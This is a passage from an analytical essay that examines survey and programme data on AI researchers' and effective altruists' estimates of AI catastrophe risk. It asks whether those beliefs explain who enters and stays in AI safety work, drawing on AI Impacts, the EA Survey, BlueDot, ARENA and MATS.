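to the overall correlation. Safety researchers were about 9% of Field's respondents and scored about 1.5 standard deviations lower than the others on the "overstated" statement. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, the gap alone would contribute 0.09 × 0.91 × (−1.5) × 1.5 ≈ −0.18. The link among researchers outside the safety field might then be very weak.

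### Does learning raise concern, or does concern prompt learning?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching researchers about alignment should make more of them worried. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject and so learn its vocabulary. If that is why familiarity and concern go together, a course on AI safety would mostly attract people who were already concerned.

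A small experiment in the survey tested whether a short reading changed respondents' concern. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose passage was a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the data were too weak to show that any passage had an effect. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, so the results can't show what months of study would do.

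Grace and colleagues' much larger 2023 survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey is part of a series run by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace reports that people who had thought about this "a little" or "very little" gave a median doom estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

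Any effect of learning in raising AI researchers' doom estimates looks small, although thinking about a subject isn't the same as studying the arguments. Gates's interviews are better evidence for such an effect, because Gates took the arguments to people who had not gone looking for them, and half reported a lasting change. Both explanations are probably partly true, but neither shows that people who become worried would want to work on the problem.

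### High estimates without much interest

AI Impacts published the latest results in the series, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. A Hungarian news article on the results, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a median of 10% for the broad question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

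The doubling of the median overstates the change in responses. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises by a fairly small amount. According to AI Impacts, between a third and a half of respondents had already answered 10% or more in 2023, depending on the question.

These figures allow a rough comparison with people in the field. At least half of the 2026 Summit attendees gave 25% or more, compared with 26% of the AI researchers. If the attendees had come from the same pool as the researchers, people with estimates of 25% or more would have been

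(0.50 / 0.26) ÷ (0.50 / 0.74) ≈ 2.8

times as likely as the others to end up at the Summit. The real ratio could be very different, because the attendees answered a differently worded question more than a year later and came from a wider range of professions. Their estimates may also have risen after they entered the field.

Many AI researchers give high estimates of the risk of disaster without having much interest in the subject. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, the option for people with a particular interest in them. If that share was similar in 2024, at least 60% of the people who put the risk at 25% or more had no such interest.

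More AI researchers support safety research than give high doom estimates or are interested in doing the research themselves. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that 70% of respondents wanted society to give research on reducing AI risks a higher priority, a view they could easily hold without planning to do any of it. Since half of the researchers gave a doom estimate of 5% or less, at least about a fifth must have both given a low estimate and supported more safety research.

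Researchers who give a doom estimate of 5% or 10% can still be optimistic overall. In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought that AI better than humans at every task was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. AI Impacts reports that nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

### What researchers mention without prompting

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey that asked researchers about their worries without mentioning extinction. The team invited 99,516 authors from an online repository of research papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories.

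Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Worries about advanced AI could be counted more broadly to include alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI itself (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these would account for at most 12% of answers, because some answers fell into more than one category.

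Five months later, half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put at least a 10% chance on extinction or something similarly bad. The two results are compatible. AI Impacts used a prompted question, which described the outcome and asked for its probability, so even people who had never thought about it had to give a number. UCL's open question recorded what came to mind unaided and allowed only one worry. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 10% chance could write "misinformation" in the UCL survey and "10%" in the AI Impacts survey.

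The surveys also sampled different people. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at six leading venues, while UCL's list included scientists who apply AI in other subjects and social scientists who study it. No one seems to have put each kind of question to a random half of the same sample, which would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

The open-ended question is probably more informative about careers, because a worry that someone mentions only when a survey asks about it is unlikely to make them look for a new job. But more than 3.4% of AI researchers might still enter the field, since people can work on their second-greatest worry. Someone who worries most about malicious use could also find plenty to do in AI safety.

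### The dispute about bias

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the 2023 AI Impacts survey undermines its value. They note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. In their view, the survey treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, and asking for a probability hides how uncertain they are and leaves out other concerns.

AI Impacts had already replied to such criticisms in October 2025. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined because of the extinction questions. It wrote to every author it could contact and paid respondents, which should have attracted people with no strong views. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Even if the dropouts and the few who skipped an extinction question had all been the least worried people in the sample, the median would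 still have been 5%.

Grace also responds to the suggestion that people say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels they must give a whole number would type 0 or 1. The answers are useful even if they aren't accurate forecasts, because they at least refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

The reply is convincing about who took part, but less so about the framing. People who had hardly thought about the subject still gave a median of 5%. This may mean that concern is widespread, or equally that people without an opinion choose a small round number when asked for an estimate. Grace concedes that respondents' forecasts are inconsistent, that non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and that it isn't clear which disasters people had in mind. She adds that, anecdotally, AI researchers often express more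 concern about things other than extinction, which the UCL team also found.

The checks also concern the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. According to Portfolio, the 2024 response rate was 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

The UCL survey is weaker evidence about the profession as a whole. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the team analysed responses from 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts objects that the team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. The team assumes there was some self-selection, but nobody knows whether it raised or lowered the number of people who mentioned existential risk.

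### Belief in AGI

Gates found that hardly anyone worried about AI risk without believing that AGI would happen, and about a fifth of the interviewees in 2022 thought it never would. In the UCL survey two years later, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely than other researchers to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so belief in AGI can evidently lead to enthusiasm as well as fear.

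That belief may now be close to universal among AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026. Only 3.9% thought nobody could ever build AGI, 22.3% thought it already existed, and nearly four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. A small poll by a news site is weak evidence, but the change since 2022 is large. If disbelief in AGI was the main thing keeping AI researchers out of alignment work, many more of them should be interested today, but nobody seems to have asked a similar group Gates's question since.

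## Surveys of the effective altruism community

Unlike most AI researchers, many people in the EA community have considered a job in AI safety, because they have heard the arguments about AI risk and the advice to choose a career by how much good it does. If beliefs about the risk influence who enters the field, the effect should be easier to see in this community.

### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey and last collected answers in late 2024. Recruitment was open, and *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* included a link for readers to share and a request for responses from a broad selection of people. About 29% of the 2,078 respondents came through a direct email, 19% through the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and 15% through Scott Alexander's blog.

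About 40% fewer people answered than in 2022. Nobody has a list of everyone in the EA community, so Rethink Priorities can't check how representative the sample is, but it suspects that less engaged people are underrepresented.

Respondents said which causes they think deserve resources, what career strategy they follow, how engaged they are and how satisfied they are with the community. The published results contain no doom estimates.

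### How highly respondents rate AI risk

In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and could give several causes the same rating. About 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and 35% gave it the top rating. Global health and poverty received similar ratings, with 30% giving it the top rating.

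People who called themselves highly or considerably engaged with EA rated AI risk higher than everyone else. Engagement predicted cause ratings better than age, gender, ethnicity, student status or the year a person got involved. The more engaged group would also give 38.9% of EA's resources to longtermist causes (those chosen mainly for their effect on the very long-term future, including global catastrophic risks), compared with 29.7% in the less engaged group. These shares are approximate, since the overall averages for the four spending categories in Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* add up to about 106%.

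People who worry about AI may become more engaged because EA is one of the few communities that takes the worry seriously. Engaged people may also adopt the priorities of those around them, or people who disagree with those priorities may drift away. A cross-sectional survey can't distinguish these explanations.

### The same rating at 5% and at 60%

Respondents who rate a cause as important are judging where resources should go, not giving a doom estimate. That judgment depends on what extra resources would achieve and on how good the alternatives are.

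Suppose Asha puts p(doom) at 5% and thinks another $1 billion of safety work would lower it to 4.5%. Ben puts it at 60% and thinks the same money would lower it to 59.5%. Each expects the money to lower the risk by half a percentage point, which would save 40 million lives in expectation if 8 billion are at stake. If they also think $1 billion spent on global health would save 200,000 lives, both will make AI the top priority.

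Two more examples show that the rating depends only loosely on the estimate. Carla agrees with Ben's 60% but thinks more money would change nothing. Dev puts the risk at only 0.1% but thinks the money would reduce it by a tenth.

| Person | Doom estimate | After another $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 5% | 4.5% | 40 million | AI safety |
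| Ben | 60% | 59.5% | 40 million | AI safety |
| Carla | 60% | 60% | 0 | Global health |
| Dev | 0.1% | 0.09% | 800,000 | AI safety |

Dev would rate AI above global health and Carla would rate it below, although her doom estimate is 600 times his. A cause rating therefore depends on both the size of the risk and how tractable the respondent thinks the problem is, and perceived tractability may matter more.

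Some respondents probably reason like Asha or Dev. Pedersen and Moss found that people tended to rate AI risk higher if they were comfortable with "low-probability, high-impact interventions". This fits both people who think catastrophe is unlikely but worth preventing and people who think it is likely but that any given project has little chance of stopping it, so we can't infer their doom estimates from the result.

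Respondents who thought the very long-term future was the most important consideration in doing good also tended to rate AI risk higher. A reader objected that many people expect AI to be dangerous within ten years, so they can worry about it without caring about distant generations. The reply was that people who rated AI risk highly would give almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes as people who rated it low. Two people with the same doom estimate could therefore rate AI risk differently because only one of them gives weight to the trillions of people who might never be born.

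### Ratings and careers

The EA Survey also covers careers, but only in general terms. 28.7% of respondents said their main approach to doing good was working full time on an impactful cause, without specifying which one, and another 26.5% said it was giving money. 15% named earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) as a career strategy, up from 10% in 2022. Someone who thinks AI is the top priority might therefore fund safety researchers rather than become one.

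Rethink Priorities has published career results by gender, ethnicity and engagement, but doesn't seem to have published them by AI rating. None of the reports planned in its *EA Survey 2024* is specifically about careers. The data would allow a simple comparison, and the organisation invites readers to request further analyses.

If people who rated AI risk highly turned out to be more likely to work full time on a cause, engagement could explain the difference. Among highly engaged respondents, 42.4% worked full time on a cause, compared with 11.7% of less engaged respondents. The overall figure was 28.7%, which implies that about 55% of respondents were highly engaged.

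Suppose 80% of the highly engaged and 55% of the less engaged rate AI a top or near-top priority, which gives roughly the published total. Suppose also that, among equally engaged people, rating AI highly is unrelated to working full time on a cause. About 31% of those who rate AI highly would still work full time on a cause, compared with 23% of those who do not. An analyst would have to compare people at the same level of engagement to avoid mistaking this gap for an effect of their views on AI.

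### Rising support without changed minds

AI risk ranked third in the *EA Survey 2019 Series*, behind global poverty and research on how to prioritise causes. By 2024 it was level with global health and poverty at the top. Average support for it has risen steadily since 2015.

The average rating can rise without anyone changing their mind. If 300 of 1,000 people give AI the top rating, and 150 of the others leave, the share giving it the top rating rises from 30% to about 35%. Newcomers who already care about AI would have a similar effect.

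Rethink Priorities could check this, because just over 90% of respondents in both 2022 and 2024 logged in or gave an email address. It has already matched people across the two surveys to study their politics, after a reader suggested that left-wing members were quitting. Its posted figures imply that it matched more than 700 people. Of the 228 who described themselves as left-wing in 2022, 27% described themselves as centre left in 2024.

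It doesn't seem to have published the same comparison for AI ratings, so we don't know how many respondents changed their view of AI risk, or in which direction. A matched sample would also have gaps, since roughly three-quarters of the identifiable 2022 respondents did not reappear in 2024. Some had presumably left the community, and others may just have ignored the survey.

In the 2024 results, respondents who rated AI risk higher were more satisfied with EA. The link was stronger for AI risk and for building the EA movement than for any other cause, though people who give high ratings on one question may give them on others too. But respondents who rated AI risk highly were hardly more likely than others to expect to be in the community three years later.

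About 86% of respondents thought they would probably stay in the community, but people who had already left were unlikely to answer the survey. Highly engaged people were about twice as likely as less engaged people to say that EA had harmed their mental health (18% against 9%). They were also more likely to say it had helped (40% against 33%).

### Reduced involvement after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. About a year later, Rethink Priorities ran a follow-up survey on the health of the community. The 398 respondents came mainly through an email to people who had taken the previous EA Survey and through posts on the EA Forum.

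Compared with a year earlier, 39% said they were less engaged with EA and 29% said they were more engaged. Average satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, slightly below the 7.0 recorded shortly after the collapse.

Most of the specific changes people reported were in how they talked about EA. Some 31% had stopped using the name while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA. Only 4% had stopped working on any EA projects, and about 3% had stopped donating. Most of these changes were common only among people dissatisfied with the community, but satisfied people had often stopped using the name too.

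Three-quarters of respondents (304 people) gave reasons for any dissatisfaction with EA. Of these, 16% (about 50 people) said a very important reason was that EA focused too much on AI, existential risk or longtermism, and 13% said the FTX collapse itself was a very important reason. Other common complaints were about leadership and about diversity and inclusion.

The 16% who cited AI were explaining why they were dissatisfied, not why they had pulled back, and some of them may not have reduced their involvement at all. The category also combines several complaints. One person might think the danger from AI is exaggerated, while another takes it seriously but thinks animal welfare deserves more money. Rethink Priorities found that people who had changed their behaviour were generally more likely to mention complaints, and suggested asking people directly in a later survey why they had changed.

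These figures measure attachment to the EA community, which can change without any change in someone's work. A safety researcher may stop going to EA events and drop the label but keep the same job, and someone who leaves a safety organisation for an animal charity may remain as involved in EA as before. People who left EA because they thought it cared too much about AI were probably not doing safety work, so the field may have lost little when they went. Their departure would also have raised the average AI rating among those who stayed.

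### What drew people into work on long-term risks

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA and AI safety work, asked people what had led them to their work. Most of the 217 respondents were involved or interested in longtermist work, which includes AI safety among other causes (Rose 2021, *Introduction & Takeaways*). Open Philanthropy invited the respondents, choosing mainly people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good.

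They were a select group in other ways. Open Philanthropy reports that they were much more engaged with EA than respondents to the EA Survey. Among them, 39% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 61% had attended one of the world's top 15 universities.

Open Philanthropy asked respondents to choose up to four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Between 45% and 50% of the 867 factors they chose were clearly connected with EA or related communities. The rest included a supportive family and a generally altruistic character.

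When Rose compared the kinds of influence that were easiest to classify, organisations received about 40% of the credit and specific people about 30%. Books, blogs and other written works received about 15%, and local groups and discussion sites about 10%. Across several measures, the most important influences included 80,000 Hours, student and local EA groups, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer.

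Bostrom and Yudkowsky are well known for arguing that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so concern about that danger probably helped draw some respondents in. Singer is better known for arguing that people should do much more for the global poor and for animals. Someone could start with his books, decide to devote a career to helping others, and only later choose AI. A high doom estimate might explain why that person chose AI, but not why they were willing to change careers for a cause.

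Respondents first heard of EA or related ideas at an average age of 20, and on average they thought 16 would have been the best age to hear of them. For many people, the process that led to a safety job may therefore have begun years before any application form could have recorded a doom estimate.

Personal contact makes the effect of beliefs harder to isolate, because a friend in the field can both persuade someone that the risk is high and tell them about a vacancy. In the 2024 EA Survey, 61% of highly engaged respondents said that contact with other people in EA had been important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged.

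Open Philanthropy's question was also poorly suited to detecting the effect of a belief. Its suggested examples included books, hobbies, programmes and things a friend had said. A person who entered the field after coming to believe that the risk was 30% could easily have listed the book that convinced her without mentioning the number.

Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy could see who they were, and some may have hoped for its funding. That could have encouraged them to praise organisations it funded or to describe their motives in flattering terms. Open Philanthropy also asked respondents how to attract people very similar to themselves, and the 126 who answered made widely varying suggestions.

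Rose describes the results as "primarily data about success stories". Most of the influences respondents described probably dated from 2015 to 2018, and Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a later edition. The survey also had no comparison group of people who had read Bostrom and kept their old jobs. Career programmes can more easily provide a comparison, because they can follow both accepted and rejected applicants.

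## Follow-ups of career programmes: who enters and who stays

Programmes for people who want to work on AI safety form a rough sequence. Introductory courses run part time over a few months, bootcamps teach technical skills in a few weeks, and fellowships pay people to do research with a mentor for about three months. Some fellows get an extension to finish their projects, after which they need a job, a PhD place or a grant. Fewer people reach each step than the one before, though many skip steps.

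Courses track attendance and projects, bootcamps often ask participants how they feel about a career in AI safety, and fellowships collect publications and mentors' ratings. Only follow-ups months or years after a programme ends can measure who enters the field and who stays. No programme seems to have published figures that link either outcome to participants' doom estimates.

### Confidence and intentions

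BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs introductory courses on AI safety, wants its graduates to have a positive impact on the world's most important problems. Because this impact is slow and difficult to measure, BlueDot uses proxies, according to *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024). In the June 2024 course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session, and 50% submitted a project, up from 36% in the previous round.

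BlueDot judged motivation only subjectively, from interviews, conversations with facilitators and participants' projects. Jones thought the course was doing an "okay, but not excellent" job of motivating people, and that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. Attendance figures therefore don't measure whether people have absorbed the argument that is supposed to motivate them.

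Some organisers count career intentions. BlueDot Impact's *First ops bootcamp lessons* reports that nine people on a short course for operations staff said they would apply for AI safety roles. BlueDot planned to check about three months later whether graduates were working in the field, which is a much better test of who enters it than stated intentions are.

ARENA, a London bootcamp that teaches machine-learning skills for safety work, comes closest to measuring motivation before and after a programme. Its seventh edition had 29 in-person participants and ran for five weeks in January and February 2026. ARENA asks participants to rate out of 10 their confidence that technical AI safety is the right career path for them.

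| Edition | Confidence before | Confidence after | Participants with confirmed safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 4 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 6 |

Confidence rose each time, but we don't know why. Participants may have become more worried about AI, or they may have found that they could do the work and liked the people. They were also answering organisers who hoped to see a rise. Whether a career seems right depends on the size of the risk, how tractable the problem seems and personal fit, so confidence could rise while a participant's doom estimate stayed the same.

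Six people had confirmed jobs at the end of ARENA 8.0, but all six had their offers before it began. Without that detail, a reader would probably have credited the bootcamp with six new entrants.

*Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* reports that the organisers asked participants beforehand how much time they were putting into AI safety, and planned to ask again three months after the programme. Hours measure effort better than confidence does, though they don't show what a person believes about the risk.

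No career programme seems to have published its participants' doom estimates from before and after taking part. The organisers of the Alignment Jam research hackathons said they had surveyed attitudes to AI safety before and after two events, and had asked about p(doom) in a separate survey, but they offered the results only privately. The Harvard audience gave doom estimates twice, but Kestin and Soares collected them anonymously, so nobody can check whether the people who became more worried changed jobs.

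### The 2022 alignment course

BlueDot's most complete follow-up covers an alignment course from 2022. The organisers received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. They estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety, based on the CVs, safety experience and career plans on the application forms.

About two years later, they checked each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people (36%) were working on AI safety roughly full time, 105 more than at the start.

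Searching online let the organisers trace people who ignored the questionnaire, but this method misses people who do safety work without mentioning it publicly. The organisers also had to judge whether each person's work was motivated by AI safety, and they had an interest in finding that it was.

Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had expressed no interest in this, because they either intended to do something else or had no plans. The organisers believe that most of the 20 would not be working in the field without the course, and that it helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

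On this reading, the course caused at most about 6% of participants (20 of 342) to enter the field, although the share working in it rose by 31 percentage points (105 people). At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20.

Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. Some people who left their career plans blank might have discovered AI safety anyway, especially students who would soon be looking for work. But some of the 85 might have given up on the idea without the course.

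The 108 applicants the organisers turned down could have served as a comparison group, but the organisers don't seem to have traced them. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average, but if 25% of them had also entered the field by 2024, the course would look much less important. The organisers also couldn't compare regular attenders with people who rarely came, because they didn't reliably record attendance in 2022.

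The split between the 85 and the 20 does not show whether people who want to enter the field are more likely to do so. Of the 342, 219 were not working in AI safety in 2024, and the organisers did not publish how many of those had also wanted to. If 100 of them had, then 85 of 185 people with that intention entered (46%), compared with 20 of 139 without it (14%). If 177 of them had, the rate would be 32% in both groups, and stated intentions would not have predicted who entered.

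Doom estimates on the application forms would have needed the same comparison with the 219.

### How MATS selects applicants

MATS selects much more strictly than the 2022 course did. In its advice to applicants, MATS says it accepts about 4–7% of them and that the strongest candidates show "clear mission alignment" as well as research ability. If selectors prefer people with certain beliefs about AI risk, new researchers will tend to hold those beliefs even if they didn't affect who applied.

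MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026, gives some idea of how strong this preference is. MATS asked the roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 programme to put several AI risks in order on the application form, and each applicant received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference ordering. An AI model helped screen applicants in the early stages, and mentors then ranked those who applied to work with them.

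The table divides applicants into fifths by score. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Fifth | Average score | Ranked by at least one mentor or team | Share of all ranked applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 3.8% | 9% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% | 12% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 8.4% | 20% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% | 25% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 15.1% | 34% |

Applicants with scores in the highest fifth were about four times as likely to be ranked as those in the lowest fifth. Across the whole pool, the correlation between score and being ranked was only 0.139. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

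This score does not measure how likely an applicant thinks doom is. An applicant who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone and one who puts the chance at 2% could both rank the risks in the reference order and score 100. Applicants also score higher for agreeing with whoever wrote the reference order, and someone who had read a lot about AI safety could probably guess the expected answer without believing it.

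It may therefore partly measure knowledge of the field. The number of types of AI safety activity an applicant listed hardly predicted ranking (52.5% on the same measure), which is some evidence against this. But counting types of activity is a crude way to gauge knowledge, because a weekend event counts as much as a year of research.

Applicants with high risk-ranking scores may also have been better researchers. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* looked at 791 applicants for empirical research who had reached the final stage and already had a combined score for research, technical and soft skills. Adding the risk-ranking score only slightly improved the prediction of who would be ranked, from 0.678 to 0.705 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the margin of error included no improvement. Mentors might have been choosing skilled people who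 happened to share the programme's view of the risks.

Whatever the reason, the people who get through differ from those who apply. The mean score, calculated from the averages for each fifth, was about 69 among all applicants and about 77 among ranked ones. This gap arose without any applicant changing their mind. If doom estimates follow a similar pattern, surveys would find safety researchers more worried than would-be researchers because of whom the programmes chose. This explanation is separate from worry drawing people in or the job changing their views.

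The filter may become stronger. An internal memo argued for selecting more aggressively for commitment to AI safety. MATS (2026), an overview of the selection analyses, recommends keeping the risk-ranking question as a low-effort and effective screen, but warns selectors not to trust it blindly.

### Does motivation on the application form predict good work?

MATS has also compared applications with mentors' later ratings of fellows. The ratings covered skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. In two of the three cohorts studied, the application data included a reviewer's score for motivation to work on AI safety.

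MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that no application feature strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts. Together, the features accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in another and 26% in the third. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis included only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, and a model with several predictors will fit some of the noise in a sample that small.

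This is weak evidence about effort, because mentors rated the quality of the work rather than how hard fellows tried. The selection process had also favoured motivated applicants, which makes any effect of motivation harder to see. Still, if motivation at the time of application were the main difference between good and poor fellows, it should have stood out more clearly. A fellow's mentor and project may matter more.

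The summer 2026 cohort could provide a better test, because MATS has risk-ranking scores for every fellow in it. MATS had no mentor ratings for these fellows when it did the analysis.

### What MATS alumni did next

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS counts both groups in the 78% it reports as working on alignment.

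Only one respondent (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, meaning research to make AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni gave the same answer after MATS had closed the data, and counting them would raise the figure to 3 of 74 (4.1%). MATS left them out because they replied late and because adding only those two late replies would be misleading. Alumni who had moved to capabilities work may have been less keen to answer.

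Some replies suggest why people stay or leave. One person said being part of the community made them more likely to work hard and to direct big life decisions towards AI safety. Another found independent research gruelling and lonely, and thought they would have been less committed without the people they met at MATS. A third said the programme made them feel they had no place in the field and slowed their involvement.

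Respondents also mentioned money and opportunity. One had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their constraints, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would make much difference. Another had a postdoctoral job on an unrelated subject and thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS published only a selection of comments, so we can't tell from them how common these experiences were, but none of these people mentioned a change in how likely they thought doom was.

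The survey also contains an indirect measure of motivation. Thirty percent of respondents said they would have taken part without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. They answered after the programme, which had usually gone well for them, so fewer might have accepted an unpaid place at the time. MATS did not report whether these people were more likely to have stayed in the field.

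### Plans and outcomes after the extension

MATS lets some fellows continue their research after the main programme. To join the extension that ran from April to July 2024, fellows needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding. MATS admitted 36 of the 50 who applied, and none of the 36 dropped out.

About five months later, MATS interviewed or surveyed 18 of the 36. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no paid job. Six were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. MATS reports in one place that 6% were at technical safety organisations, and in another that about 17% had found work at "established orgs", which may include employers outside safety.

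Most fellows had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone with that plan succeeding, and at least one of them was unemployed. One person did join such a company, in a technical role outside safety. One fellow co-founded a safety organisation and two entered or continued a PhD, as they had planned.

The main obstacle may have been a shortage of jobs rather than fellows' ability. MATS reports that mentors evaluated 56 fellows at the end of the main programme, before this extension, and thought that 41% could receive a job offer from a safety team at an AI company. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups only partly overlap and mentors may have been generous.

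MATS also asked 16 fellows near the end of the extension what made them uncertain about their careers. At least 60% worried about their technical experience, which kind of job to aim for, and competition for limited positions. No more than 30% questioned their motivation, thought about switching to other causes, or wondered whether "alignment is unsolvable".

Some people in this group doubted that alignment was tractable, but practical worries were more common. They had just spent months on alignment research and wanted to continue, so anyone who had decided the problem was hopeless would probably have left earlier.

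### The survey of late 2025

The employment results from the survey of 123 alumni in late 2025 are hard to believe. MATS breaks down the answers of 106 respondents by cohort. Based on those percentages, about 101 of them (95%) worked at an AI safety organisation and about 86 (81%) worked at a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. At least 81 people would have to be in both categories.

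That might be possible if MATS counted companies such as Anthropic as safety organisations. But then most alumni would have joined the companies that the 2024 extension fellows had found hard to join. The written summary also conflicts with the percentages, since it puts the share of respondents working at safety organisations at 50–80% or more in each cohort. It seems at least as likely that MATS misclassified employers.

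When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. All four help people get jobs, and the published list has no category for a change in beliefs about AI risk.

MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

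### Does staying in the field mean having a job?

MATS now tells applicants that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. It had trained 446 fellows when it published these figures.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an independent project, reports a similar retention figure. Its author searched LinkedIn profiles and found 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS. A preliminary analysis suggested that about 80% were still working in AI safety. The author relied partly on AI tools to extract the data and on personal judgement to decide what counts as safety work, and calls the result directional rather than conclusive.

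The profiles covered an estimated third to a half of all alumni. A reader noticed that the project had found only 218 of the 446 MATS fellows, and suggested that people who had left the field might be less likely to list the programme because it would mean little to their new employers. If so, the 80% figure is too high.

Of the 647 fellows in the same dataset, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. In all, 12.4% had done one before and 11.1% had done one after, so about 13 people must have done both. None of the 33 fellows from the two smallest programmes had gone on to another fellowship. Among the other seven, the share who had done so ranged from 6.9% for MATS to 20.2% for ERA, which seems to act as a feeder for other programmes.

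The true rates of repeat fellowships are probably higher, because some of the 647 fellows were still in their first fellowship and people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. A repeat fellowship isn't necessarily a bad sign; one reader compared it to a student doing several internships. Another wondered how many fellows return mainly for the money.

A person who moves from one fellowship to another counts as retained, and so does someone living on a six-month grant. In the 2024 survey, independent researchers made up more than a third of the respondents who were still working on alignment. They made up a third of the extension fellows whom MATS followed up, some of whom worried about depending on grants. So a retention rate of about 80% could be accurate even if far fewer than 80% have a stable job. (Whether this insecurity also wears people down is a question for surveys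 of strain.)

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that a lack of senior researchers to supervise juniors was making organisations extremely selective in hiring and keeping promising people out.

This scarcity makes a link between doom estimates and retention harder to detect. Suppose 80% of very worried fellows and 60% of less worried ones want to stay in the field, but only half of those who want to stay can find a job or a grant. Retention would then be 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 20. A follow-up with a few dozen people in each group could easily miss a gap that small.

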